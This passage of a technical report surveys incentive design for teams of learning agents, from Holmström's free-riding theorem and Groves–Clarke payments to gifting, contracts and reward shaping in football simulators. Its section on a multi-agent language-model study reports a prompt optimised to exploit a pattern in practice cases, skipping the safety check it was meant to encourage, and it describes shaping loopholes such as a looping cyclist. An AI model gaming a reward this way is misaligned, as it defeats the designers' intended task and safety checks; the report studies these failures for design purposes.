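| Members share equally | 1.5 | 1.81 |
| One random member gets nothing | 1.5 | 1.62 |
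| One random member gets everything | 1.5 | 0.80 |

Only the massacre contract deters shirking here. Rasmusen proved more generally that if any budget-balanced contract can achieve efficient effort, the massacre contract can, because it exposes a shirker to the greatest risk. He also noted that his model leaves out luck in production. If luck affected output, the team would sometimes hold the lottery even though everyone had worked, and the massacre contract would then do more accidental harm than the scapegoat contract.

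The lottery does not help with ordinary reinforcement learners, which maximise their average return. A one-in-five chance of the whole output is worth the same on average as a fifth of it, so such an agent would shirk as much as it does under equal shares, and its reward would be noisier.

### The case for fixed shares

To offer a bonus for full output, the designer must also know a lot about the team, including what full output is. In *Robust Incentives for Teams*, Dai and Toikka (2017) ask what a designer should do if the members may have options it doesn't know about. They judge each contract by its worst possible result.

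In one example, the more productive of two agents wins a bonus, and the agents split it if they tie. Each agent can, without effort, guarantee a win against a teammate who is working normally, such as by stealing credit for the teammate's output, but if both do this, nothing gets produced. In the only equilibrium both do it, and the designer pays the bonus for no output. To rule out such cases, a contract has to make each member's pay rise linearly with every other member's pay. The contract with the best guarantee gives each member a fixed fraction of the output's value.

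Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, reaches a similar conclusion for the case where everyone knows the average output for each combination of efforts, but not how widely output varies around that average. Zuo shows that if any member's pay is not a straight-line function of output, the only equilibrium that holds under every possible pattern of variation is for everyone to make zero effort. The result assumes that the team produces nothing if any one member stops working. It also sets a very high standard, since a contract that fails under some patterns can still work under the one the team faces. But in the earlier example, luck that left average output unchanged was enough to make the bonus of 0.8 useless.

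The case for straight-line pay depends on members being able to affect one another's results. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024) finds that if the designer knows members are identical and can't affect one another's results, the best robust contract is not a straight line, though each agent's pay still depends on how another performs. Footballers affect one another constantly, so fixed shares are the safer choice for them, but fixed shares allow the free riding that Holmstrom described. In the five-member team, the designer would accept a surplus of 0.9 because it doesn't trust the scheme that is supposed to yield 2.5.

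### When the limit applies to AI agents

A designer who sets every agent's reward can usually avoid this choice. Groves (1973) notes in a footnote to *Incentives in Teams* that if pay is only a "success indicator", it need not add up to any fixed part of the organisation's payoff. Each of the five agents could receive a reward equal to the team's whole output. The rewards would total 25 for an output of 5, and nobody would have to supply the other 20.

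| What each of five agents maximises | Effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of output, minus all of its own cost | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| All of output, minus all of its own cost | 1 | 2.5 |
| A fifth of the surplus | 1 | 2.5 |

In the last row the rewards add up to exactly the surplus, yet effort is efficient. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agents share their costs as well as their output. Each agent gets a fifth of what its effort produces and bears a fifth of what that effort costs. A team of workers usually can't share costs this way, since nobody can measure how tiring the work was, but a designer can count the tokens an agent writes or the energy a simulated player uses.

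The theorem therefore applies to AI agents when they divide output but bear their own costs. This happens when owners split a real prize and each pays for its own agent's computing. It can also happen inside a single laboratory if the designer gives each agent an equal share of the team's score but deducts a penalty for that agent's own tokens. The designer can avoid free riding by giving each agent the full score or by moving the penalties into the team reward. Removing the penalties would also work, since each agent's share of the output is highest at the same effort as the whole output. But agents would then have no reason to stop when further effort costs more than it is worth.

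Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether language models respond to private costs in the way the theory predicts. Two agents each have to choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. An agent can find out which of its partner's options is unsafe and warn the partner, but it has to pay a fee and give up a local reward of 0.35. In the main test of incentives, a script played the partner, and the warning made the team succeed. Success was worth 1 in total, and Malenfant varied the share of it that went to the agent being tested. The warning pays for that agent only if

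share > 0.35 + fee

With equal shares, the agent loses by helping when the fee is above 0.15, although the team gains as long as the fee is below 0.65.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule closely. It never paid for the information when its share was 0.05 below the predicted threshold, and always paid when its share was 0.05 above it. Across nine fees, the share at which it began to help in most cases differed from the predicted threshold by an average of 0.013. The average difference was 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

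Other models helped at their own expense. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 paid for the information in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, and Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3 per cent. Both answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so they had not misunderstood them. In some of their written reasoning, they acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first. A designer shouldn't rely on such generosity, however, because when Fable 5 played the complete game with no scripted partner, it acquired the information in 55.6 per cent of cases when it was free and in only 5.6 per cent at a fee of 0.15.

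Rewarding the result can also remove the effort it was supposed to encourage. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the prompt of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to improve its score in the game. Team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while the rate of buying information fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. The new prompt relied on a pattern in the practice cases, where the option with the highest stated value was always the unsafe one. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant broke the pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

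### Reporting fitness to the coach

Owners may also have information about their agents that the team needs. Suppose a coach has to decide whether three players from different owners should press their opponents or sit back. Pressing would raise each player's expected prize by 6, but it also takes energy, and only the player knows how much that effort costs. The cost is 1 for A, who is fresh, 4 for B, and 10 for C, who is tired. Pressing is therefore worth 5 to A, 2 to B and −4 to C. The total is 3, so the team should press. But if the coach asks the players for their costs, C can claim 14, which lowers the total to −1 and leads the coach to have the team sit back.

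Groves solved this problem for a firm whose head bases decisions on reports from division managers. A manager who keeps the division's profit may gain by sending false information. Groves therefore also pays each manager what the other divisions can expect to earn, according to the reports, minus a fixed charge. The manager's own profit and this payment add up to the whole firm's profit, apart from the charge. The head is already trying to maximize that total, so lying can only make the decision worse.

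For the players, the Groves payment is the value that the other two report for the coach's decision:

| Player | Own value of pressing | Groves payment | Total | Clarke charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C | −4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

Every player now ends up with 3, the team's total gain, and wants the coach to press whenever that total is positive. If C lies and the team sits back, C gets 0 instead of 3. Telling the truth is best for C even if the others lie, because the coach then maximises C's own value plus the others' reported values, which is what C receives. But someone has to fund the payments, which add up to 6.

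The Clarke payment, named after the economist Edward Clarke, avoids this expense. It takes the Groves payment and subtracts what the other players would have gained if the coach had ignored this player's report. A player can't influence that amount, so reporting the truth is still best. *Incentive-based Decentralization* explains the principle as people paying for the loss their choice causes everyone else. Without A, the others' values add up to −2 and the team would sit back. A's report changes the decision and leaves the others 2 worse off, so A pays 2. Neither B nor C changes the decision, so they pay nothing. If C claimed a cost of 14, C would change the decision and owe 7 to avoid a loss of 4.

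The coach now has 2 left over and can't safely return it to the players. If the coach divided it equally, C could claim a cost of 12 instead of 10. The team would still press, but A's charge would rise from 2 to 4 and B would have to pay 1, so C's refund would rise from 0.67 to 1.67. The money has to leave the team to keep players reporting honestly. Even then, players can cheat together. If B claims a cost of 2 instead of 4, A's charge disappears and B still pays nothing, so A could reward B.

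Teams can deal with some kinds of private information without an outsider. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (Garicano, Meirowitz and Rayo, 2017) uses the example of professional cycling, where a team decides each day which rider to support and only the riders know how fit they are. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained about a day when he was strong but his team worked for an unwell teammate. In the paper's model, riders who receive a share of the prize also reimburse the same share of their teammates' effort costs. Each of these riders then receives a fraction of the surplus, as in the last row of the five-agent table, so he has no reason to exaggerate how well he would ride. The scheme works only if the riders can see one another's efforts and the team is valuable enough to them that nobody refuses to pay.

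This works when the private information is about how much a rider's effort will achieve. If it is about how much the effort costs him, he can overstate the cost that his teammates reimburse, and Garicano and colleagues show that the team then needs an outsider to reach full efficiency. The pressing example belongs to this second case, because the coach doesn't know what pressing costs each player. A laboratory that runs all three players in its own simulator avoids the problem because it can read their remaining energy from the game state.

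## Letting agents pay one another through gifts and contracts

A coach needs authority over all the players to collect charges from them, but two owners can make a deal without a coach. In pass-or-shoot, when A passes, B gains 0.5 goals per attack and A gives up 0.3. B could pay A out of its own reward and leave both better off. Whether agents learn to do this depends largely on what triggers the payment.

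### Gifts with no conditions

The loosest arrangement lets any agent hand over reward whenever it likes. Lupu and Precup introduced this idea in 2020 under the name gifting. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, analysed a version in which each agent chooses its action and its gift at the same moment. If agent i gives away gᵢ and the other N − 1 agents divide it equally, agent i's reward changes by

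−gᵢ + (1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ gⱼ

These changes add up to zero, so gifts redistribute reward without creating any. Wang and colleagues proved that in a game played once, gifts neither add nor remove equilibria in which every agent plays a fixed action. Whatever the others do, an agent gains gᵢ by keeping the same action and giving nothing, so no agent gives at equilibrium and the game is the same as the original.

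Suppose B gives A 0.4 in pass-or-shoot, whether A passes or shoots. A still earns 0.3 more by shooting, so the gift lowers B's reward without changing A's incentive.

When a game has several equilibria, gifts can still affect which one the learners reach. Wang and colleagues tested this in Stag Hunt, where two agents each choose to hunt or forage. Each gets 2 if both hunt. An agent that forages always gets 1, and one that hunts alone gets a negative reward r. It is an equilibrium for both agents to hunt, and also for both to forage. Hunting is the better choice only if the partner hunts with a probability above (1 − r)/(2 − r), and a partner that has barely begun to learn is unlikely to hunt that often.

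| Reward for hunting alone | Partner must hunt with probability above | Runs ending in joint hunting, no gifts | Same, with gifts of 10 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.75 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 0.88 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Each percentage comes from 1,024 training runs. Gifts helped when hunting alone carried a heavy penalty and did slight harm when it didn't. About four runs in five still ended badly. With four players at the middle level of risk, gifts raised the success rate only from 5.1 to 7.4 per cent.

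Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to gifts making hunting less risky. In a single round that can't fully explain it, because a gift that arrives whatever the receiver does adds the same amount to the payoffs from hunting and foraging. Their learning equations suggest that gifts also change the giver's behaviour. Because giving lowers an agent's own reward, the agent gradually learns to stop, and as it does so it shifts towards hunting or foraging without a gift, whichever it already does more often. An agent that hunts somewhat more than it forages can therefore end up hunting all the time, even though its partner doesn't yet hunt often enough to make that worthwhile.

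Two later methods build the giving into the agents. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) uses a form of reward sharing in which each agent estimates its relationship with each of the others and uses that estimate to compute what fraction of its reward to give them. *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) has agents exchange tokens of acknowledgement, and reports significantly more cooperation than under earlier peer-incentive methods in three social dilemmas. Such rules suit a designer who controls every agent, because an owner who can edit only its own agent would be tempted to stop it from giving while it still receives from the others.

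### Learning what to reward

B's gift failed because A got it for shooting as well as for passing. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) built agents that tie payments to what the receiver does. Their simplest test, Escape Room, has two agents, a door and a lever. An agent that leaves through the door earns 10, but the door opens only while the other agent pulls the lever and loses 1 for doing so. When trained on their own rewards alone, the agents never earn anything positive. If the agent at the door pays the other 2 for pulling the lever, it nets 8 and its partner nets 1.

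Yang and colleagues found that adding an action such as "pay 2" and letting ordinary reinforcement learning find out when to use it works poorly. The payment reduces the giver's reward immediately, but the benefit comes only after the receiver has changed its policy, which takes many episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning connects an action with rewards later in the same episode, so it accounts for the giver's loss but not the eventual benefit.

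Their method, LIO, gives each agent a second learned function, separate from its policy, which decides how much to pay the others for what they do. One round of training goes like this:

1. The agents play an episode and pay one another according to their current payment functions.
2. Each agent updates its policy using its own reward plus the payments it received.
3. The agents play again with the updated policies.
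4. Each agent adjusts its payment function to raise its own reward in the second episode, minus a charge for what it paid in the first.

The last step multiplies the effect of a change in the payment on the receiver's update by the effect of the resulting policy change on the giver's reward. A giver must therefore know or model how its teammates learn.

Yang and colleagues proved that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if they can compute these effects exactly. In experiments, LIO agents consistently found the best outcome in Escape Room and came close to the best division of labour in Cleanup, the game of river cleaners and apple pickers. But these agents all learned in the way the givers expected. A rival owner could train a lever-puller that refuses to move for less than 9, because the agent at the door would still gain from paying it.

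### Fining teammates

Punishment has the opposite problem to gifting. Everyone benefits when a free rider reforms, but the agent that imposes the fine loses some of its own reward. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) proposes APC, a method that tries to impose fines only where they work.

Each agent first trains a network to predict which of a teammate's actions would hurt its own reward most. It counts an action as defection if the network gives it a higher probability than it would have if all actions were equally likely, and it fines the worst actions most heavily. The agent also tracks whether fines reduce defection. It fines a defector with probability 1 minus the fraction of past periods in which fines failed, so it mostly stops fining a teammate that never responds.

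A public goods game shows how large the fines must be. Five agents each decide whether to put 1 into a pot, which the game triples and splits equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own 1 and so loses 0.4. If each of the four others fines a non-contributor δ, contributing gives the higher payoff when 4δ exceeds 0.4, or δ exceeds 0.1. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, agents cooperated fully when δ was at least 0.3, at every punishment cost tested, up to 1.4. When δ was 0.2, they cooperated fully only if punishing cost the punisher 0.4 or less. The calculated threshold doesn't reflect this effect because the cost of punishing others is the same whether or not an agent contributes, so it drops out of the comparison.

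Tang and colleagues then used four games that unfold over time. In the Coin Game, for example, an agent that picks up a coin of the other agent's colour gains 1, and the other agent loses 2. The figures below are the group's total reward, not counting fines or the reward lost by imposing them.

| Game | APC | Untrained defection network | Always fine defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game (2 agents) | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
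| Snowdrift (4 agents) | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag Hunt (4 agents) | 19.0 | 0.01 | 19.0 |
| Foraging (12 agents) | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from recognising defection. Adjusting how often to fine made almost no difference when all the agents were learning, because they soon stopped defecting. It did reduce punishment costs against opponents whose behaviour never changed.

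These agents don't choose to punish, though. The method computes the fines they impose, and their policies learn only how to play. An owner who stopped their agent from fining others would be free riding in another way, by saving the cost and leaving the policing to other agents.

The test for defection also measures only harm to the punisher. In pass-or-shoot, a fine above 0.3 from B makes A pass, but A then ends up with 0 instead of 0.3, so its owner would rather not play with B. If A scored with probability 0.6 and B still with 0.5, A's shot would hurt B just as much. B would still fine A for shooting, and a large enough fine would make A pass, so the team would score less.

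### A fine that both agents accept

Contracts deal with the consent problem by requiring agents to agree in advance. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen et al., 2022) describes how this can work for learning agents. Before play begins, one agent proposes a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on what happens, with the transfers adding up to zero. If any other agent vetoes the proposal, they all play the original game. Otherwise, the rule binds everyone and the transfers happen automatically.

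In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives each agent −2 and mutual cooperation gives each −1. Suppose the agents sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 1.5. The payoffs, with the row agent's first, become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Defect** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

When both defect, the two fines cancel. Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the other agent does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium and neither agent has to trust the other. Any fine above 1 would work, since defecting gained exactly 1 in the original game. Both agents should sign, because each expects −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

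A payment of 1.5 for cooperating would produce the same table. The payment has to depend on the action, and neither agent can be allowed to back out. Without enforcement, an agent that owed 1.5 at the end of the game would earn more by keeping it.

### Why every equilibrium is efficient

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a much more general result: in the game with contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium achieves the highest possible total reward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of policies that remains an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, so no agent relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out.

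The idea behind the proof is that the proposer profits from making the total as large as it can:

1. If anyone vetoes, the agents play the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each then gets −2.
2. No agent accepts a contract that leaves it with less than that. The proposer can therefore keep at most the group's total minus what the others would get without a deal.
3. This amount is greatest when the total is greatest. The best total in the prisoner's dilemma is −2, so the proposer can get up to −2 − (−2) = 0.
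4. A suitable contract comes as close to this as the proposer likes. It fines every departure from the best joint plan heavily enough to deter it, then adds fixed payments that leave the others very slightly better off than without a deal.
5. If an equilibrium had a lower total, the proposer would gain by offering this contract instead, so it couldn't have been an equilibrium.

The fourth step needs three assumptions. Everyone must observe the full state and all actions, because otherwise payments can't depend on who departed from the plan. The set of allowed contracts must include the one the proposer wants, and someone must enforce the payments. The guarantee also fails when several agents can propose contracts.

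The ideal contract for a football match would have to specify the best joint action in every possible situation, and a designer who already knew those actions would have little need for contracts. In practice, the agents can choose only among simple rules, such as a fee per pass. In the journal version of this work, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) show that richer sets of contracts lead to higher welfare even when agents don't observe everything. But richer sets take longer to search. A proposer can judge a contract only after its teammates have learned how to play under it, so a good contract can look bad when the agents first try it. Haupt and colleagues reduce this difficulty with a training method inspired by multi-objective reinforcement learning.

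### Contracts with two, four and eight agents

In their experiments, Christoffersen and colleagues compared contracts with three alternatives: training each agent separately on its own reward, training the agents jointly, and gifting. They used teams of two, four and eight. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma they trained on, the total rewards were:

| Number of agents | Separate training | Contracts |
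|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 8 | 64 |

The first column of totals is for mutual defection and the second is for full cooperation. Contracts doubled each agent's reward in the smallest team and multiplied it by eight in the largest. Joint training is a benchmark for what a single designer could achieve. Wang and colleagues' proof implies that gifting gives selfish agents no new reason to cooperate in a game played once.

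The experiments also covered games that simulate traffic, pollution and the use of a shared resource, but the paper reports those results in bar charts without printed values. The prisoner's dilemma is a favourable case because it has two actions, one of which is plainly selfish, and a single fine is enough to correct the incentives. It is harder to tell a selfish shot from a good one.

That difficulty is greater for language-model agents, because their agreements may concern things that no program can simply count. In 2023, *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* tested formal contracts in the video game Minecraft with several copies of Voyager, an agent that plays by prompting a language model. The set-up also needed a mechanism for judging the contracts.

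### Who keeps the gain from a pass

B can offer A a contract that pays p for each pass. A prefers passing when p is above 0.3, and B prefers the deal to no deal when p is below 0.5. Any price between 0.3 and 0.5 raises the team's expected goals per attack from 0.3 to 0.5, so total welfare doesn't determine which price to choose.

The theorem implies that the price depends on which agent proposes the contract. If B proposes, it offers barely more than 0.3 and keeps almost the whole gain of 0.2. If A proposes, it asks for almost 0.5. Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma, a proposer free to add a fixed payment would take 0 for itself and leave its partner at its starting payoff of −2. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge the fairness problem that the proposer can take all the benefits, even though the contract makes the group efficient.

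A fair price isn't obvious. The table uses the equality measure from the start of the report, which is 1 when both players have the same return and 0.5 when one player has the entire return.

| Price per pass | A's return | B's return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (B proposes) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 (equal gains) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 (A proposes) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A had 0.3 before the deal and B had nothing, so splitting the gain equally makes their returns less equal than letting B keep all of it. A tournament host must decide whether the price should equalise gains or returns. The host could also fix the price in the rules or draw lots to decide who proposes.

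The lowest price also has a practical drawback. At 0.31 per pass, A gains only 0.01 by passing, while the reward from a shot varies from 0 to 1. A would need about 2,100 shots to reduce the random error in its estimate of their average value to the size of that gain. At 0.4 per pass, it would need about 21. A proposer may therefore earn more by paying a learner above the lowest price, at least until the learner has learned to pass.

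Bargaining can distort training, too. If A improved its shooting from 0.3 to 0.4, the lowest price A would accept would rise to 0.4. A's owner would then have a reason to spend training time on a shot that A never takes, to get paid more for passing.

### Why these contracts escape Holmström's limit

The transfers in a contract add up to zero, yet the result is efficient. This doesn't contradict Holmström's theorem, which concerns payments that depend only on total output, because a contract can depend on what each agent did.

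In the five-member team with equal shares, a member that cuts its effort from 1 to 0.2 gains 0.32, whatever the others do. Suppose a contract requires any member whose effort falls below 1 to pay 0.4, split equally among the other four. Cutting effort now leaves a member at least 0.08 worse off, so all five work fully, and no money enters or leaves the team. This contract punishes only the member responsible for a shortfall, whereas under Holmström's conditions a rule has to punish everyone.

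The team has to measure individual effort, but not perfectly. Suppose a monitor flags 90 per cent of shirkers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those who work fully. Shirking then raises the chance of a fine by 0.8, so the fine has to exceed 0.32/0.8, or 0.4. If the monitor flagged only 50 per cent of shirkers, the fine would have to exceed 0.8. As the two rates approach each other, the necessary fine grows without limit, and the team faces Holmström's problem again.

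A simulator records every action, so a laboratory can usually write such contracts without a monitor. When agents with different owners meet in a tournament, the host has to supply that record and enforce the payments.

### When an outsider pays

The host could also pay for passes itself. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The host, as the principal, wants to spend as little as possible, and what it has to spend depends on what it can observe. If A keeps its reward of 1 for each of its own goals, the cheapest payments that make passing as good as shooting for A are:

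| What the host observes | Payment to A | Expected cost per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.3 per pass | 0.3 |
| Who scores each goal | 0.6 per goal by B | 0.3 |
| Only the team's total goals | 1.5 per goal by either player | 0.75 |

In the last row, the host can't tell who scored, so it also has to pay when A shoots and scores. This makes shooting more attractive and raises the bonus needed to outweigh it, which more than doubles the host's cost.

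Paying 0.3 for the extra 0.2 goals per attack is worthwhile for the host only if it values a goal at 1.5 or more. If it can observe only total goals, it must value a goal at 3.75 or more. B gains 0.5 from every pass and would gladly pay 0.3 for it. Unless the host has its own reasons to want passes, it can save its money by recording them, enforcing payments and letting the owners agree on a price.

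A host that pays a learning agent has to hold its offer steady long enough for the agent's behaviour to change, for the reason Yang and colleagues identified. If the host judges the payment after a few matches, it will see the cost before the change in behaviour and may cancel a scheme that was about to work.

### Markets among agents

A deal between two players is manageable, but a large group would need many separate contracts. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) discusses markets in which AI agents trade help with one another, perhaps in their own currency. In one example, a robot pays another for the time and energy it spends on a nearby task, while a third agent sells information about whether the price is fair. The paper doesn't test these proposals in experiments.

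Such a market gives a team a way to pass credit back along a chain of agents. If one agent answers a user with help from a second, which relied on a third, Tomašev and colleagues want each agent to receive a share of the answer's value according to how useful that agent was. Agents would then have a reason to specialise in what they do well.

Suppose a third player, C, has the ball. C can shoot and score with probability 0.2, or pass to A, who can pass on to B. If each buyer pays the lowest price that the seller will accept, B pays A 0.3 and A pays C 0.2. The team's expected 0.5 goals are then divided into 0.2 for C, 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B. The players reach this division without working out a counterfactual or consulting a central critic. But the prices reflect what each player could earn without the deal, not how much it contributed. C gets less than half of the total, even though the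 team would never have had the ball without C.

Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and agents that bargain thousands of times a day could turn a small advantage into a large one. They suggest giving every user the same starting budget and auctioning shared resources, such as computing power or priority for urgent tasks. They judge fairness by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's envy test, which requires that after the auction no user prefers another's purchases and leftover money to their own. Tomašev and colleagues concede that equal budgets don't fully solve the problem, because a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly or get more out of what it buys.

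Markets are riskier than a single contract between A and B because automated traders can react to one another faster than people can intervene. This is the usual explanation for the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices suddenly collapsed. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance how freely money can move between an agent market and the ordinary economy. A separate currency with controlled exchange would contain some of the damage, though it would have to remain convertible to be useful. The equivalent in a tournament would be credits that owners can spend on passes during the event, with a limit on how many they can exchange for prize money afterwards.

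## Adding bonuses for passes, shots and possession

Sharing or trading reward helps only if the players earn some. A football team at the start of training earns almost nothing, because players who act at random hardly ever score. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for events that often lead to goals, such as a completed pass or a won tackle. This is called reward shaping, and it can speed up learning a great deal, but players may learn to collect the bonuses instead of scoring.

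### Learning from goals alone

Most of the work on this problem uses Google Research Football, a free 3D simulator. *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the simulator, along with full matches at three levels of difficulty and a set of simpler practice scenarios. A 90-minute match lasts 3,000 time steps. At each step, every player picks one of 19 actions, such as running in one of eight directions, passing or shooting. The simulator's basic reward is 1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one.

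A beginner team that scores once in ten matches gets one positive signal every 30,000 steps, and that signal doesn't show which of the players' many actions helped. Discounting can weaken the signal further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a goal 500 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of its value, compared with 78 per cent at 0.9995.

Rewarding only goals can still work if the designer can simulate a very large number of matches. In *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained ten outfield players with rewards only for goals scored and conceded, and the players beat the simulator's built-in team at its highest difficulty. With 250 matches running in parallel, the players reached an 80 per cent win rate in about five hours. With 150 matches and a smaller computer, they took about 16 hours.

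Training was most reliable with no discounting. One run with a discount factor of 0.995 failed until the researchers reduced the penalty for conceding from 1, and it learned fastest with a penalty of 0.2. Beginners concede far more often than they score, so a full penalty can make almost everything they try look bad. A designer can therefore try a higher discount factor and a smaller penalty before adding bonuses.

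### The rewards of a winning team

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity is Strength*, describe a system that won both the five-a-side and the eleven-a-side tracks of a 2022 competition in Google Research Football. They used these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Win or lose the match | 2 or −2 |
| Score or concede a goal | 1 or −1 |
| Gain or lose possession | 0.2 or −0.2 |
| Secondary attack | 0.1 |
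| Successful sliding tackle | 0.1 |
| Hold the ball | 0.0003 |
| Out of bounds | −0.001 |

Some of these rewards went to every player and others only to the player who completed the task. The main system used only the rewards in the first three rows, because Sun and colleagues worried that too many hand-made rewards would narrow its range of strategies. They gave the other bonuses to variants of the system, which served as opponents with different styles.

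In Song and colleagues' simplest scheme, for example, all teammates share the reward for a goal, adjusted for their positions. The scorer and the player who made the assist each get an extra reward, and a player who loses the ball gets a penalty. In one training run, the team's goal had a weight of 5 and an individual goal or assist had a weight of 0.2. Ignoring the adjustment for position, the scorer and the passer each got 5.2 and everyone else got 5. In the pass-or-shoot example, A would then expect 0.3 × 5.2 = 1.56 from shooting and 0.5 × 5.2 = 2.6 from passing, so passing would still be the better choice for A with these individual rewards.

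A player that receives the bonus for holding the ball at every step needs 1/0.0003, or about 3,333 steps, to earn as much as a goal, which is longer than a match. The bonus may still affect the player's choices, because the alternative to holding the ball is an attack that will probably fail.

Suppose a player has the ball with 1,000 steps left. It can keep the ball until the end, or take a shot that scores with probability p and otherwise loses possession. Ignoring the reward for winning and everything after the shot, shooting is worth

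p − 0.2(1 − p)

With the discount factor of 0.9995 that Sun and colleagues used, holding the ball for 1,000 steps is worth 0.24. The player therefore shoots only if p is above 0.36, compared with 0.17 without the holding bonus. A bonus that looked negligible would stop a player with a 30 per cent chance of scoring from shooting.

Sun and colleagues wanted a cautious style for protecting a lead, and the variant they trained with the holding bonus did become more cautious. When four of their systems each played 100 games against the same opponent, this variant kept the ball longest and passed least, while the main system scored the most goals. The bonus would not have suited a designer who wanted more attacking play.

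Bonuses for passing are easier to exploit, because players can pass many times in a match. *Towards Better Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Exploration* (Baghi, Sjölund and colleagues, 2025) describes the rewards of TiZero, a system that plays football. TiZero gets 0.05 for each successful pass, so 20 passes are worth as much as a goal. Two defenders who passed to each other every ten steps would complete 300 passes in a match, worth as much as 15 goals. TiZero still won about 95 per cent of its matches against strong opponents, so players don't always exploit such loopholes. Opponents who chase the ball also make this one harder to exploit.

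Song and colleagues had trouble with passing bonuses. Players passed more often, but most of the extra passes were unnecessary and could easily lose the ball. A penalty for losing the ball discouraged passing altogether, and the right balance was hard to find. They had more success using an opponent that pressed hard, against which players learned to pass even when their only rewards were for goals scored and conceded.

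### Paying for positions instead of events

A well-known failure of reward shaping dates from 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for making progress towards a goal. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015) recounts that the cyclist learned to ride in a loop, collecting the progress reward repeatedly. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give a football equivalent, in which a robot rewarded for getting the ball can earn more reward from touching it than from scoring.

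Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem more promising. When the game moves from state s to state s′, the player receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor the player already uses. The player gains reward for moving to a better state and loses it again for moving back.

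For example, the potential could be 0.1 times the ball's distance up the pitch, measured from 0 at the team's own goal line to 1 at the opponents'. Ignoring discounting, moving the ball from the halfway line to 0.8 earns 0.03, and moving it back loses 0.03. If the designer instead gave 0.03 for each such advance and deducted nothing for retreating, 34 trips back and forth would earn more than a goal.

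The extra rewards cancel over a whole episode. After T steps, they add up to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential to 0 at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The players can't change the starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a bonus isn't of this form, there are environments in which it makes players learn a worse policy.

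The deduction at the final step is easy to forget. Suppose a training episode starts with the ball on the halfway line and ends when the team loses it. In the example, the extra rewards should add up to −0.05 however the attack ends. Without the final deduction, a team that loses the ball at 0.9 keeps a bonus of 0.04, so it has a reason to run forward and lose the ball there.

The argument also works for teams. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, consider one player while holding the others' policies fixed. All of that player's policies lose the same amount, so its best reply to its teammates and opponents doesn't change. Since this is true of every player, the game keeps the same Nash equilibria, even if only some players receive the extra reward. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum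 Stochastic Games* (2014) proves the same result.

One row of the competition table comes close to this form. If the potential is 0.2 when the team has the ball and 0 otherwise, the team gets about 0.2 for gaining possession and −0.2 for losing it. With a discount factor of 0.9995, the formula also deducts 0.0001 for every step the team keeps the ball, whereas the holding bonus adds 0.0003. The guarantee also depends on who gets the reward. If one player gets 0.2 for winning the ball and a teammate gets the penalty for losing it later, the first player keeps its 0.2, so winning the ball repeatedly becomes worthwhile in itself.

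### What potentials can't do

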